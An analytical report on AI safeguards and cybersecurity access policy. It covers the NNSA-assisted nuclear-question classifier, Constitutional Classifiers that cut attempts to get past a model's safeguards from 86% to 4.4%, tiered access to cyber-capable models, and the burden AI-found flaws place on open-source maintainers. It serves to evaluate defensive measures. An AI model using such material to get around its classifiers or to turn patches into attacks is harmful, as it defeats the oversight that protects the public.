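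Anyone could download the design software used in the study, so the work did not need a sealed model, and an attacker might have discovered the weakness independently. The team did need private cooperation with the screening companies. Anyone without it would have found it much harder to learn which variants got through, and could not have repaired the screening software. Secrecy before the repair was therefore well justified. It is harder to judge whether the tiers are still necessary, since a skilled person could generate new variants with the same kind of tool. The tiers do keep attackers from finding that work already done, and honest researchers only have to fill in a form and wait.

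### Recognising questions about nuclear weapons

In the third case, Anthropic wanted a classifier for its model that could distinguish people seeking help with a nuclear weapon from students, doctors and power engineers. The government specialists with the dangerous knowledge needed to recognise worrying questions work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear arsenal. They couldn't simply give Anthropic examples, because US law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment it is created.

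Anthropic described the solution in August 2025, in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. NNSA specialists first tested Claude models in a secure setting for about a year. They used what they learned to write a list of warning signs, worded so that they could share it with Anthropic. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and tried it on hundreds of invented prompts, some harmful and some harmless. The NNSA compared the results with its own judgement, and Anthropic revised the classifier. The specialists could correct the classifier's mistakes without explaining the underlying physics, and no one had to show the government real customers' conversations for the test.

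The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. But if 100 of the prompts were harmless, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of 3/n, which would mean 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of its real traffic, it flagged some harmless discussions of nuclear news. Invented prompts may also be easier to classify than questions from someone trying to avoid detection.

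Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a more basic doubt in an interview with *Wired*. She argued that if a model never learned sensitive nuclear material, the NNSA's failure to extract any is little evidence of whether its tests were thorough. This weakens any claim that the testing proved the model safe. It matters less for the classifier, which is meant to recognise a worrying question whether or not the model could answer it.

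Methods that used no sealed information were already fairly effective. *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Anthropic published earlier in 2025, described filters trained on examples that a model wrote from a plain list of permitted and forbidden topics. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get past a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. A nuclear filter built this way would catch a crude request for a bomb design, but it might miss an innocent-looking question about a material or measurement that only a weapons designer would recognise as a warning sign. The NNSA's list should help filters catch such questions.

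It is reasonable to believe that the officials' help improved the classifier, but outsiders can't say by how much, because Anthropic didn't publish a comparison with a classifier built without the list. The NNSA could make that comparison with little work by scoring both classifiers on the same secret prompts and releasing the two percentages.

### A narrow or a broad circle of defenders

Anthropic (2026) started Project Glasswing with a small group of users. The argument for limiting the group is that a few companies maintain code that billions of people use, so a fix there protects everyone who installs it. Each additional user also increases the risk of a leak, and the company believed that nobody had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse of such a model.

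OpenAI chose broader access, releasing GPT-5.5 to the public with fewer refusals for vetted defenders. The argument for this is that Microsoft can repair Windows, but a hospital's own staff have to fix its badly configured network, and attackers won't wait until the hospital is given access.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on where the dangerous flaws are. A small group with access can remove flaws in shared code for everyone, but if most flaws are in each organisation's own systems, many organisations need access. Glasswing's figures slightly favour wider access, since partners found 129,000 flaws in their own systems while Anthropic found 5,500 in open-source projects. However, the partners had far more people searching, and the code of a company such as Microsoft or Apple is also shared by its customers.

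Within weeks, on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) set out a way to reach people who would never pass the vetting. Most of the risk comes from users who can steer the model directly, so the company began to build Mythos 5 into security products that return only a particular result, such as a suggested patch or an alert, and give users nowhere to type a request for an attack.

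This is a good compromise for people who scan code they own. It works less well for other people's code, because a capable attacker can use a patch to find the flaw, as the Firefox experiments showed. Anthropic restricts its own scanning product to customers' own code and requires a person to approve each patch. Every partner's product would need the same limits.

In October Anthropic said that every tier of its verification programme would include its most capable models. OpenAI had meanwhile become stricter, and by November the two companies had almost swapped positions on access for individual researchers. An individual researcher doing defensive work could have some restrictions lifted on Anthropic's strongest model, but not on OpenAI's newest.

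Both now sort users by how much harm a capability could do, which is more sensible than either original position.

### Who is left with the repairs

When many people are finding software flaws, the work gets harder for those who have to fix them. In October OpenAI researchers discovered a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Higgins used the case in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* to describe how much of the internet depends on unpaid volunteers. Vlad Korsunsky of the security company Tenable told him that many projects still have a single maintainer, who wrote the program to solve a personal problem and never planned for businesses to rely on it.

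In response to the shortage of reviewers, Anthropic has moved some of the work to open-source maintainers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, a service that sends a model's findings to a project without a human check. Before the launch, professional testers examined 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to report, found that 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and rejected one.

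The maintainers of curl had a worse experience. Of 34 reports they published, they judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be minor ones, and had yet to assess the other nine. If each report takes two hours to check, all 34 will take 68 hours, and they have led to only six small repairs so far. Curl is unusually well audited, so other projects may get more from the service. But a maintainer's judgement that a fault is worth fixing is a better measure of a report's value than a tester's confirmation that the fault is real.

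The scanner covers only projects whose maintainers ask for it, maintainers can pause the reports, and unreviewed findings carry no 90-day deadline. Help Net Security also quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption code protects much of the web. He called AI reports from about 18 months earlier appalling, but said that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. A report with a working exploit saves an engineer most of the checking. Without a deadline, however, an unreviewed flaw could stay secret and unrepaired indefinitely.

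The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others also gave $12.5 million in March to help maintainers sort and repair flaws. Divided evenly among the 680 projects Anthropic had contacted by November, that would be about $18,000 each, perhaps enough for a month of a security engineer's time. Anthropic has given a further $4 million in direct donations, while its $35 million fund consists of credits for using Claude. The credits can help maintainers draft and test patches, but can't be used to pay volunteers to review them.

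Some large firms do the repairs themselves. IBM and Red Hat say they have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, and they adapt each fix to the old versions that companies still run. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that customers of the scheme get these patches directly, while everyone else must wait for the public release. The two firms named no libraries and gave no severity ratings, so a small company can't tell whether it is exposed. A fair defence of the scheme is that paying customers finance repairs that eventually reach everyone. That defence would be stronger if the firms also published how long outsiders had waited for each fix.
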